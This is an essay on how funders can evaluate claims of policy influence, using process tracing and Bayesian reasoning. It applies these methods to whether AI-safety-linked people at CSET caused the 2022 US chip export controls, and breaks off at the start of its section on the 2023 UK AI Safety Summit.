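Expert advice has produced mixed results. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators on bills while working in a Southern state legislature for a caucus, a group of members with a shared interest. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) found that policy research raised the rate at which legislators put their names to bills by 60%. One briefing was critical of its bill, and support for that bill fell.

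When outsiders supplied the expertise, *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found no detectable effect in any of four experiments with three lobbyists in two states. In the first, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well briefed members in person about bills to help veterans. In the other three, each covering about 200 legislators, lobbyists for colleges emailed randomly assigned information about education funding, and the researchers counted tweets of support.

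The first experiment also included an insider, a member of the caucus's staff who gave other legislators the same information as the veteran did. These legislators backed 26.7% of the bills they were briefed on, compared with 16.3% in the control group, but by chance the staffer had been given more of the bills that were already popular. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate an effect of 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be from −2 to 10 points. Their conclusion that the insider was influential depends heavily on the earlier experiment. The estimate for the veteran, −1.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, is also too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

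These experiments may understate what a small network can do, for two reasons. First, the bills had already been drafted, and an expert may have the most influence while officials are still deciding what to write. Second, Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, argues from two further experiments that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow. If so, some of the effect spreads to the control group, and comparing the two groups will miss it.

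### From base rates to a prior

A reviewer usually hears about a policy because it was adopted. She therefore wants to know what share of such successes came from the work, which is

share due to the work = increase in the success rate / success rate with the work

| Who received the information | Success rate without it | Increase | Share due to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors who attended the session (Hjort and colleagues) | 32% | 10 points | 24% |
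| Legislators who received research (Zelizer) | not needed | 60% of the rate | 38% |
| Legislators briefed by an insider (Camp and colleagues) | about 16% | 4 points, uncertain | about 20%, perhaps zero |
| Legislators briefed by an outside advocate (Camp and colleagues) | about 16% | none detected | none detected |

A prior of about 20% is reasonable for an organisation that had real access to the decision-makers. This figure is a judgement by analogy, since none of these experiments placed an expert inside a ministry for two years. I would go lower for one member of a large coalition, or for a policy the administration had promised in its manifesto, and higher for an obscure technical rule that nobody else was working on.

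A reviewer should not use her confidence that lobbying works in general as the prior for a particular claim of influence. *Informational Lobbying*, another online review, gives 85% confidence that supplying information to officials can shift policy. Someone could accept that figure and still think it unlikely that a particular think tank shifted a particular policy.

### Process tracing

She can use *process tracing* to investigate what happened in the case she has to judge, which base rates can't show. This method tests a causal claim about a single case by checking for the evidence that the claim and rival explanations should each have left.

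She begins by making the claim precise. "We influenced the policy" is hopeless, because almost any evidence fits it. "The ministry would not have adopted this policy by the end of 2025 without our report" can be wrong. Then she lists the other ways in which the policy could have come about, along with what each should have left behind:

- The ministry had already decided. There should be drafts, budget requests or job advertisements from before the think tank's first briefing.
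- Another organisation did the persuading. Its staff should appear in the meeting records, and its ideas in the early drafts.
- An event forced the government to act. Governments that the think tank never approached should have adopted similar policies at about the same time.
- The think tank and the ministry drew on the same source. The wording they share should appear in some older document.
- Officials wanted the policy and used the think tank as cover. They may have suggested the report's conclusions, or even commissioned it.

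She should write this list before she looks at the evidence. Otherwise she is likely to notice whatever fits the grantee's story and never look for the older document.

Some traces are much stronger evidence than others. Stephen Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, sorted them by how certain we are to find the trace if the claim is true and how unlikely we are to find it if the claim is false. This gives four tests.

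A *hoop test* is one that a true claim must pass. For example, the think tank's report must have reached the ministry before the ministry decided. Failing this test nearly rules out the claim, but passing it doesn't prove much, because many reports that had no influence also arrived on time. A *smoking-gun test* is one that strongly supports a claim if passed, such as finding an internal email in which an official writes that she changed the plan because of the report. Failing it hardly weakens the claim, since officials rarely write such things down.

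A *straw in the wind* is weak evidence for or against the claim, such as an official's regular attendance at the think tank's seminars. A *doubly decisive* test either confirms the claim or rules it out. A complete drafting file might do this if it showed every version of the plan and the reason for each change, but outsiders almost never get one.

The next table puts invented but plausible probabilities on each example and starts from a prior of 20%.

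| Test | Chance of finding the trace if the claim is true | If it is false | Probability of the claim if she finds it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the report arrived in time | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Smoking gun: the email | 20% | 2% | 71% | 17% |
| Straw in the wind: the seminars | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Doubly decisive: the full drafting file | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |

The approval of the malaria vaccine soon after Josh Morrison's campaign is only straw-in-the-wind evidence that the campaign influenced it. The claim that the Carnegie-funded report gave Senators Nunn and Lugar the idea for their programme can be true only if they didn't already have the idea. Ash Carter's account suggests that the claim fails this hoop test. The weaker claim that the report helped to win votes doesn't depend on who had the idea first.

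The "if she doesn't" column applies only if she looked properly. If the ministry refused to release its emails, she hasn't run the smoking-gun test, so she can't count it as failed.

### A worked example with matching text

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, 2017) sets out how to do this kind of reasoning with numbers, using a Chilean tax reform as an example. *Process Tracing and Bayesian Updating for Impact Evaluation* (Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce, 2017) develops a version for programme evaluators and tries it on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

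Suppose a think tank claims that a ministry would not have adopted a policy without its report. The reviewer's prior is 20%. She then discovers that two paragraphs of the ministry's draft closely match the report. She thinks there was a 0.6 probability of such a match if the claim is true, since officials who rely on a report often borrow its language. If the claim is false, she puts the probability at 0.15, because officials also borrow language from reports that made no difference to them. Then

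probability of the claim = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.15 = 4, which turns odds of 1:4 into even odds. This is a big change, but 50% is still far from the certainty of "we wrote the policy", which an annual report might claim because the text matches. The result also depends heavily on the prior. She would end at 31% with a prior of 10%, and at 73% with a prior of 40%.

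Now suppose somebody tells her that both texts may have copied an academic paper from two years earlier. If they did, the probability of a match is 0.6 whether or not the report had any effect, so the match is no evidence of influence. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that they did, the probability of a match when the claim is false becomes (0.7 × 0.15) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.285.

| What she believes about a common source | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
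|---|---|---|
| There is none | 4 | 50% |
| 30% chance that both texts copied one | 2.1 | 34% |
| Both texts certainly copied one | 1 | 20% |

When a paragraph in a policy resembles one in an earlier paper, both may draw on an older source. This is a serious problem in a small field, because the same few people write for several organisations, comment on each other's drafts and later take jobs in government. An afternoon searching for older versions of the two paragraphs could therefore be more useful than several more interviews.

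She might also find something that could only have come from the think tank, such as an arithmetic mistake in its report that the ministry's draft repeats. That would be a smoking gun only for the claim that officials used the report. They could have copied from it to save time after deciding on the policy for other reasons.

Suppose she had begun with a 20% chance that there would have been no policy without the report, a 30% chance that the policy was coming anyway but officials used the report to write it, and a 50% chance that they never used it. Suppose also that the chance of a copied mistake is 20% in either of the first two cases and close to zero in the third. After finding the mistake, she should rule out the third case. But the first two keep their old ratio of 2:3, so the probability that the report caused the policy rises only to 40%. To raise it further, she needs evidence about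 what the ministry would have done without the report, which more matching text can't provide.

Fairfield and Charman say the hypotheses should exclude each other, so it helps to separate "caused the policy" from "supplied the words". They also require each new piece of evidence to be judged given the earlier evidence. Suppose the minister gives a speech that uses the same phrases as the draft. Taken alone, the speech might also have a likelihood ratio of 4, and a careless reviewer would multiply the odds by 4 again, raising them from 1:1 to 4:1, or from 50% to 80%. But if a speechwriter copied the draft, the speech adds no new evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

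All these probabilities are guesses, and two careful people may guess differently, but they can see exactly where they disagree. If a grantee thinks a match had a 2% chance of arising by accident and the reviewer thinks 15%, they can count how often official documents match other reports on the same subject that nobody claims were influential. Befani and Stedman-Bryce recommend a "contribution trial", in which the people involved agree on what evidence to look for, and how much it would prove, before anyone collects it. If the grantee has agreed beforehand that a missing meeting record would count against its claim, it can't easily explain the gap away afterwards.

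Advocates can make their influence easier to test by giving a proposal an unusual name or structure. If the government later adopts something with that name, it is much less likely that both drew on a common source. An adviser who needs the minister to feel that she came up with the idea herself may have to give up this advantage.

### Other methods

*Contribution analysis*, which the evaluator John Mayne introduced in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001), is less demanding. The evaluator writes out the theory of impact, gathers evidence on whether each step happened, considers what else could have produced the result, and assembles a "contribution story". She then collects more evidence on the story's weakest parts. If the steps happened as expected and other influences don't explain the result, she can reasonably conclude that the programme contributed.

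Contribution analysis suits a long programme with many partners, where nobody expects to find one decisive meeting. But every step can happen even when the work made no difference because officials had already chosen the policy. The conclusion therefore depends on how hard the evaluator looks for rival explanations, and she has no rule for how much each piece of evidence should count. Befani and Stedman-Bryce designed their method to provide one.

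Andreas Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compared process tracing with two methods that can cover many cases with less work. One is *preference attainment*, which compares what each group wanted with what it got. Suppose we place proposals for an AI law on a scale from 0 (no new rules) to 100 (the strictest proposal). The ministry starts at 50, a safety group wants 80, and an industry group wants 20. If the law ends at 60, it has moved 10 points towards the safety group.

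The method does not depend on anyone's account of events, and it counts losers as well as winners. Baumgartner and colleagues similarly scored every side 2, 1 or 0 according to whether it got all, part or none of what it wanted. But the law may have moved to 60 because of an election or a scandal. The safety group may have wanted 65 and asked for 80 as a bargaining position. A group can also get a perfect score by asking for whatever the government is about to do.

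The other method is *attributed influence*, in which a researcher asks advocates, officials and rivals who had influence. It can uncover private conversations that left no written record, but the answers also reflect reputation, and there is some evidence that reputation is a poor guide. Fortune magazine used to survey people who worked in Washington and publish a list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organisations there. Baumgartner and colleagues found that having more of these organisations on a side did not make that side more likely to win, so the list would not have helped a donor pick winners. This does not quite refute the list as a measure of power, since on 17 of the issues the listed groups were opposing each other, and a powerful group can lose to another powerful group.

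Dür advised combining the methods because they fail in different ways. A funder with 50 grants could use preference attainment to see which grantees got what they wanted, ask insiders about those cases, and trace the few where the answer would affect a large decision.

A funder can also ask people who have no stake in the answer. Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* describes interviewing a range of experts to find out where they disagree and what evidence they rely on. It also describes "red teaming", in which internal and external reviewers look for flaws in the case for a grant. This is a good defence against a researcher becoming too attached to her own recommendation. But an outside expert can usually judge only whether a claim of influence is plausible. To find out whether it is true, the funder can ask someone who took part in the decision and who neither works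 for the grantee nor depends on its funders.

The funder should choose that referee itself rather than accept a name from the grantee, and should ask how the decision came about before mentioning who has claimed credit for it. AI governance is a small field, so it may be hard to find someone who was present when the decision was made and has no ties to the funder or the grantee.

Founders Pledge also forecasts how likely advocacy groups are to succeed and checks its *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It points out that a grant with a 1% chance of success is worth a thousand times as much as one with a 0.001% chance, but a funder can't easily tell the two apart from a track record. Even if every grant had a 1% chance, a funder would need about 300 independent grants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Calibration is much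 more useful for intermediate steps, such as whether a bill will get a hearing, because these happen often enough for a funder to score its forecasts.

### Should funders judge the advocates instead?

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (2011) argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* that much of this effort was misdirected, because politics is too chaotic for anyone to judge a campaign by its results. Opponents adapt, so a tactic that won last year may fail this year. A defeat can help bring about a victory ten years later, and a well-run campaign can lose because of an unrelated election. They concluded that funders should evaluate advocates rather than advocacy. A good advocacy organisation reads the situation well, changes its plans quickly and has a good reputation among influential people. Recognising one takes trained judgement, so evaluation is more like a craft than a science.

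Some evidence supports judging the organisation rather than its influence on a particular bill. Baumgartner and colleagues call the search for single factors that predict policy change "a fool's errand", and the fights they studied lasted long enough to make a verdict after two or three years seem premature. Judging the organisation also avoids a bad incentive. A grantee that has to prove its influence on a particular bill may stick with a hopeless one because it promised to, or choose one that was going to pass anyway.

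Unpredictability makes influence hard to forecast, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a reviewer from establishing it afterwards. For example, nobody could have known in January that a minister would read a certain memo on a delayed train and change her mind, but it may still be possible to establish in December that she did. Process tracing was designed for single cases, so it doesn't need the same tactic to work twice. If the records are missing or secret, the reviewer can legitimately report that the evidence barely changed her initial estimate.

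A funder also needs a way to tell whether an advocate is skilled. Reputation can mislead, as the Fortune list suggests, and Jason Green-Lowe complains that AI safety donors judge groups informally and may favour people they get on with. If the funder relies on an advocate's past wins instead, someone has to check whether she was responsible for them. A skilled advocate should have some traceable influence after ten years, even if none is visible in a given year.

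I think Teles and Schmitt are right about the decision to renew an organisation's general funding, which has to be made long before the results are clear. They are much less persuasive about claims that an organisation caused a past policy. A foundation can't afford to investigate every such claim, but each year it could pay an outsider to investigate five chosen at random, along with a few campaigns that grantees had written off as failures. Grantees wouldn't know in advance which of their claims would be checked.

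## Did AI safety work cause the US chip export controls of 2022?

The American chip controls are among the most important policies that anyone has credited to the AI safety community, so an outside check of its claims of influence would probably start with them. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a rule to keep advanced chips and the means of making them out of China. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) describes the rule's five parts. First, nobody in any country could supply China with the most powerful graphics processors used for AI without an American licence, which the bureau would normally refuse. Second, American companies could not sell China certain machines for making advanced chips. Third, they could not sell it parts or technology that Chinese firms could use to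 build such machines. Fourth, Americans needed a licence to service or support advanced chip factories in China. Fifth, foreign-made items that depend on American technology could not go to Chinese supercomputers, or to 28 companies that had supplied computing to China's military.

The strongest claim about CSET is that these controls would not have happened without it and Open Philanthropy's money. Hostile critics come closest to asserting this. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, Jacob Davis called longtermists "key players" in President Biden's decision. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and many of them worry about AI. Davis went further in a 2024 Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, writing that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully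 directed" by CSET.

A more moderate claim is that the United States would have tightened its controls anyway, but later or with less attention to AI. Several former officials made a similar claim about Tarun Chhabra, who had come to the White House from CSET. In the magazine article *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, they described his skill and determination as central to making the chip strategy happen.

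The most modest claim is that people from CSET helped design the controls. The best source for this is Carnegie Endowment (2026), a history of Biden's China policy by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who interviewed 33 former officials.

### From the think tank to the White House

CSET opened in February 2019. In April 2020, its research fellow Saif Khan published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* with Carrick Flynn, who had previously worked on AI governance at Oxford. They argued that China could build advanced chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the machines. If those countries refused, China would have to keep importing its best chips. Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to use that dependence to block chip sales to particular buyers and for particular uses.

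The centre had links with the AI safety community. Khan's colleague Remco Zwetsloot, who appeared with him in the same month on the Brookings podcast *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions* (2020), was also an affiliate of the Oxford centre that Allan Dafoe led.

CSET made similar recommendations in other papers. *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* advised the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to bar exports of advanced chipmaking machines, and with South Korea and Taiwan on "targeted" controls on the chips themselves. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* likewise recommended limiting what China could buy for its chip industry while keeping China dependent on imported chips.

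Other people were working on the same problem. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, released *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) in the same month that Khan and Flynn published their plan. It called for a new approach to high-end technology exports and used chips as its main example. That autumn, in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, Layton (2020) sorted participants in the debate over chipmaking machines into three camps, which favoured no restrictions, a balanced approach, or a full separation of US and Chinese technology.

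The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that reported to Congress, recommended in 2021 that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was a member, but not all of the commission's influence can be credited to CSET. The commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google. According to *Linkpost: Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, an effective altruism forum post that summarizes Davis's first article, Davis treated Schmidt as a leading longtermist. A commenter objected that many people have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI without being longtermists.

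When Biden took office in January 2021, several people from CSET went to work for him. Matheny became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security. Chhabra became senior director for technology on the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Khan joined the NSC that April. Ben Buchanan took a White House technology post and later became its special adviser on AI.

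According to the Carnegie Endowment, a core group of officials arrived with a strong sense that restrictions would be necessary. The NSC's technology staff had settled on their approach by the summer of 2021, when a committee of the most senior national security officials approved their strategy paper. Chhabra and Chris McGuire, a former director of research at the AI commission, looked for weak points in China's chip supply and the legal powers to exploit them, and had a first plan by late 2021.

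Getting the plan through the government took most of another year. Every department agreed that there should be controls, but the Treasury wanted much narrower ones. Its officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did, and thought it safer to keep the Chinese dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had similar doubts, and chip companies such as Nvidia lobbied hard against the plan.

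About six months before the rule came out, Chhabra and Matheny had breakfast with Alan Estevez, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau. They told him they were planning something big and would need his help, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. Estevez remembers the White House asking for restrictions on more items than his department wanted.

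Biden eventually sided with the NSC. An unrelated event, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, then affected the timing. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's furious reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

This is fairly strong evidence that former CSET staff pushed for broad controls and overcame real opposition. Estevez and a senior Treasury official, who had no reason to flatter the NSC, describe the same division between the departments. But Chivvis and Hsia warn of possible "self-aggrandizements" by the people they interviewed. Most of their endnotes on the origins of the controls cite one or both of two anonymous interviews with former White House officials, held on consecutive days in September 2025. The story also reflects well on the White House, since it credits people there with seeing the danger early. Chivvis and Hsia don't discuss Khan or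 Buchanan in their account of the controls, apart from citing one of Khan's papers in an endnote, so the case that the two men influenced the rule still depends mainly on the jobs they held.

### What CSET proposed and what the government did

If CSET had supplied the plan, the rule should resemble its papers. The rule's controls on chipmaking machines do, but its controls on chips are very different.

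| | CSET's papers | The rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for making advanced chips | Bar them jointly with the Netherlands and Japan | Bar American machines without waiting for allies |
| The most powerful AI chips | Keep selling them, but block dangerous users and uses | Refuse them to everyone in China |
| China's dependence on imported chips | Preserve it and use it as leverage | Give up much of that leverage for the best AI chips |

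The difference over allies is the less important one. In War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), the rule appears as a risky gamble that the administration took without any other country's support. But Rasser and Wolf write that White House officials had been discussing restrictions on machines with the Dutch and the Japanese ever since Biden's inauguration. So the administration seems to have tried CSET's approach, failed to get agreement in time, and gone ahead alone. (Wolf worked at CSET himself, so his praise for the rule is not an independent opinion.)

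The difference over chips is harder to dismiss. CSET's researchers had argued for keeping China dependent on chips from democracies. In 2022 the Treasury talked about the value of keeping China dependent on American technology, while the former CSET staff in the White House took the opposing side. CSET's position did differ from the Treasury's, because Khan and Flynn also wanted to deny China the machines it would need to become independent. Still, anyone who knew only CSET's papers would not have predicted a ban on selling the best AI chips to any Chinese customer.

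The rule also went beyond the AI commission's advice. A few weeks before it appeared, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The failure of earlier, targeted controls is a good explanation for the tougher line on chips, and it has nothing to do with CSET. Gregory Allen describes this failure in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. The centres bought them through shell companies instead and went on building some of the world's leading supercomputers. China also had a policy of making commercial technology available to its military. Allen concludes that American officials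 gave up trying to separate military buyers from civilian ones.

This counts against Davis's theory that CSET directed the rule. It counts less against the claim that former CSET staff shaped it, since they may have changed their minds after leaving, or may have wanted more all along than they thought it wise to publish.

### The other causes

The United States was already using chip supplies to put pressure on China when Khan and Flynn published their plan. In May 2019 the Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a list of firms that others need a licence to supply. *The Missing Chips* (Bown, 2021) describes this as an attempt to cut off Huawei's supply of parts, especially chips. The attempt was clumsy at first because factories outside the United States make many American-designed chips.

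In 2020 the Trump administration closed the gap with the *foreign direct product rule*, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Every chip factory uses some American tools, so the rule "subjected all semiconductors on the planet to American law", as Kevin Wolf said in a comment published by CSET. The Biden administration used the same rule in 2022 to cover AI chips made in other countries.

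The Trump administration had also found the weak point that CSET became known for, China's reliance on foreign chipmaking equipment. By January 2020 it had pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale to China of a machine essential for making the most advanced chips. Khan and Flynn's paper came out three months later, so the idea can't have originated there. CSET may have refined the idea or won it more supporters. In December 2020 the administration restricted SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, because of its support for China's military.

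Chhabra gives much of the credit to this earlier work. In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said he had inherited it from Matt Pottinger, who worked on the NSC under Trump, and credited Pottinger with starting the technology fight in 2018 and 2019. Like Ash Carter's account of the Nunn-Lugar Act, Chhabra's account is more credible because it plays down his own part.

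The White House also didn't need a new law. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and Layton thought it already required some restrictions on chipmaking machines, in spirit if not in letter. The government could also forbid Americans to support the development of weapons of mass destruction abroad, and in 2022 it stretched this power to cover the servicing of advanced Chinese chip factories. Once the president had decided, no vote was needed, so the findings of Baumgartner and colleagues are a poor guide here.

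The politics also favoured tougher controls. Six months before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* (2022) reported support in both parties for at least some strengthening of technology restrictions. The Pentagon was worried that China's military was catching up, and Nvidia was about to release a much better AI chip. Controls also tend to grow once they exist, which is one lesson *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws from CoCom, the arrangement through which Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. More restrictions were therefore likely to follow those on Huawei and SMIC.

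But general hostility to China does not explain why the government chose this particular policy. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warns that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China, and the Treasury's opposition shows that people inside the government had doubts too. Trump's measures had targeted individual companies or shipments. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), an international law article, calls those earlier efforts "scattershot" and the comprehensive approach of October 2022 new. According to former officials, as well as Chivvis and Hsia, the NSC's technology staff were largely responsible for turning a series of actions against companies into a limit on the computing power available to a whole country.

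### Which claims survive

Chhabra and Matheny's part in the planning is well documented, and neither critics nor former colleagues dispute it, so the claim that people from CSET helped to design the controls is almost certainly true. "Design" is safer than "write", because the Commerce Department issued the legal text. But the claim would be true even if CSET had made no difference to the policy.

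The claim that there would have been no such controls without CSET and its funder is much less likely. Davis's evidence in its favour is that people in a position to shape the rule had said publicly that they wanted to use export controls to slow China's progress in AI. That gives them a motive and an opportunity, but it doesn't tell us what other people would have done in their place. For the claim to be true, three things must hold:

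1. Without Open Philanthropy's money, nobody would have set up a centre like CSET.
2. Without the centre, the officials who pushed for the controls would have lacked the jobs, the knowledge or the wish to do so.
3. Without their push, there would have been no comparable controls before Biden left office in January 2025.

The first is quite likely, because Open Philanthropy provided most of the money. The second is doubtful. Matheny had already run the intelligence community's research agency, and Chhabra had worked on China at the Brookings Institution, another think tank, so both could well have joined a Democratic White House anyway. McGuire came from the State Department and the AI commission. The third is also doubtful, because other pressures were already pushing American policy in this direction. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the rule, and would have drawn officials' attention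 to AI chips if the NSC had not. If the three probabilities are 80%, 30% and 40%, the claim has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 10%. These are guesses, but they would have to be much higher to make the claim likely.

The evidence is better for the middle claim, that without CSET the controls would have come at least a year later or focused much less on AI. The technology staff had a strategy within months of Biden's inauguration, well before most politicians were interested in large AI models, and they won approval for broader restrictions than the Treasury and Commerce wanted. If other officials had run the process, narrower controls on machines and on particular Chinese companies would have been a natural next step.

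A reviewer could start from the 20% probability suggested earlier for an organisation with real access to the decision-makers. There might be a 90% chance that former CSET staff would lead the push if the claim is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. That ratio of 3 would raise the probability to 43%. The mismatch between CSET's papers and the rule might have a 50% chance if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false, which would lower the probability to 35%.

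The 30% is the most disputable figure. An administration that already wanted tough controls would have looked for staff who understood chips, and CSET was an obvious place to find them. If there was a 60% chance that former CSET staff would have led the push even if the centre made no difference, the estimate drops to 21%, almost the same as the reviewer's starting figure. The higher estimate may itself be too high, because the starting figure already assumes that the organisation had access.

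So the middle claim is plausible but unproven, and it depends on who would otherwise have had the jobs and what they would have done. A researcher could use the 2021 strategy paper to trace which ideas came from CSET's research and which had arisen inside the government, and could ask members of Biden's transition team who else they had considered for Chhabra's post. The researcher could also find out what Chhabra and Matheny thought about chips before they worked at CSET. If they already favoured broad controls in 2018, the centre may have contributed little beyond employing them for two years.

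The claim is stronger for Chhabra and his colleagues than for CSET. A different NSC team would quite likely have produced later or narrower controls. Donors who want to know whether their money mattered still need to find out whether CSET changed who was on that team, or what its members knew or wanted.

### Fear of catastrophe and rivalry with China

Even if CSET brought the controls forward, officials may have imposed them for reasons other than preventing an AI catastrophe. An official who expects AI to become very powerful, and wants the United States to have it before China does, has good reason to support the controls whether or not she believes that AI could escape human control.

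The government's stated reasons for the controls were about China. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* lists several, including faster military decisions, autonomous military systems, the design of nuclear and other weapons, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) also describes the rule as a step in a new American strategy for technological competition with China.

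Official reasons are weak evidence of private motives, though, and in this case there is direct evidence that they were incomplete. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that language model development had been "a big focus" in 2022, but that it was easiest to explain to people that the chips went into computers for nuclear modelling and weapons design. Those uses were real, he said, but too small for export controls to affect much. If officials left language models out of their simplest public explanation, they could have left out a fear of catastrophe too.

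Hindsight may have affected Chhabra's memory, since ChatGPT made language models famous after the rule came out. But the rule's technical limits support his account. CSIS says the rule covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Chips that work together in a data centre to train large AI models need both abilities, while a games console chip can be very powerful without exchanging data that fast.

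NSC staff also assumed that AI would improve rapidly as computing power grew, so that small restrictions imposed early would have large effects later. This view was common in the AI safety community before it was common in Washington. The community's forecast of AI progress may therefore have influenced the controls, even if its fears about AI did not. But the NSC was also talking informally to the leading AI companies, where many researchers held the same view, so CSET was not the only possible source.

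There is much less evidence of concern about losing control of AI. The officials in the Carnegie history talk about winning a race with China to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Chivvis and Hsia write that the administration included AI safety in its efforts to agree on limits with China only late in its term. Those efforts produced an understanding in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would control the launch of nuclear weapons.

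ChinaTalk's interviewer asked Chhabra how much small probabilities of "weird sci-fi stuff" had influenced policy. Chhabra answered by talking about coding and cyberattacks. By then he headed national security policy at Anthropic, a company that openly discusses catastrophic risks from AI, so he had less reason than most former officials to hide such a motive.

CSET's researchers sometimes linked AI safety to competition with China. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* argued that democracies could ensure that people developed the technologies resulting from advanced chips "safely and ethically" if they controlled the chips' production. On this view, keeping ahead of China is a way to make AI safer. This argument could have persuaded someone worried about catastrophe to support the controls, but there is no evidence that it persuaded Biden. He reportedly thought it was common sense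 not to give China technology that could endanger American lives.

Fear of catastrophe could still have contributed indirectly to the controls, because it was one of Open Philanthropy's main reasons for funding CSET. If the centre changed who worked on the NSC or what they knew, some of that money helped to produce the controls. But its former staff seem to have won the argument by appealing to rivalry with China, and Sullivan justified the controls as a way to maximise America's lead. When Open Philanthropy made the original grant, it had complained that national security officials cared too much about maximising that lead.

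## Did AI safety work cause the UK AI Safety Summit of 2023?

On 7 June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host the first major global summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. That spring, people in or close to the AI safety community had published two open letters and a newspaper essay about the dangers of AI. The second letter came out eight days before Sunak's announcement. This timing suggests that they may have persuaded him, but it doesn't prove it.

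The claim that AI safety work caused the summit can mean three things. The first is that there would have been no summit without that work. The second is that there would still have been a summit, but about something else, such as jobs or disinformation. The third is only that people from the AI safety community helped to run it.

### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

| Date in 2023 | Event |
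|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, less than four months after ChatGPT |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The British government publishes a white paper on regulating AI |
| Mid-April | The Financial Times publishes an essay by the technology investor Ian Hogarth on the race to build "God-like AI" |
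| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on the risk of extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit on a visit to Washington |
| June | Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
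| 24 August | The government names the venue and the dates |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

In March, ministers saw AI mainly as an opportunity. In its white paper, the UK Government promised a "pro-innovation" approach and mentioned existential risk in passing, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central team would watch. In *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, Hayward (2023) called the government "keenly light touch" and wary of creating new laws or a new regulator.

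But in the same white paper, ministers already wanted Britain to "lead the global conversation" on regulating foundation models. It came out only a week after the pause letter, so the letter can't have had much to do with this ambition. Between March and June the ambition stayed the same, but the government began to talk more about danger.

That change had begun before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. On 19 May, LBC's *Rishi Sunak* (2023) reported that Sunak wanted "guardrails" for AI, with jobs and disinformation among the threats. Five days later he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), covers risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats" and describes Britain as "well placed to lead" the international discussion.

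More than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UK government's press release about the summit, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned their warning near the top.

### The extinction statement

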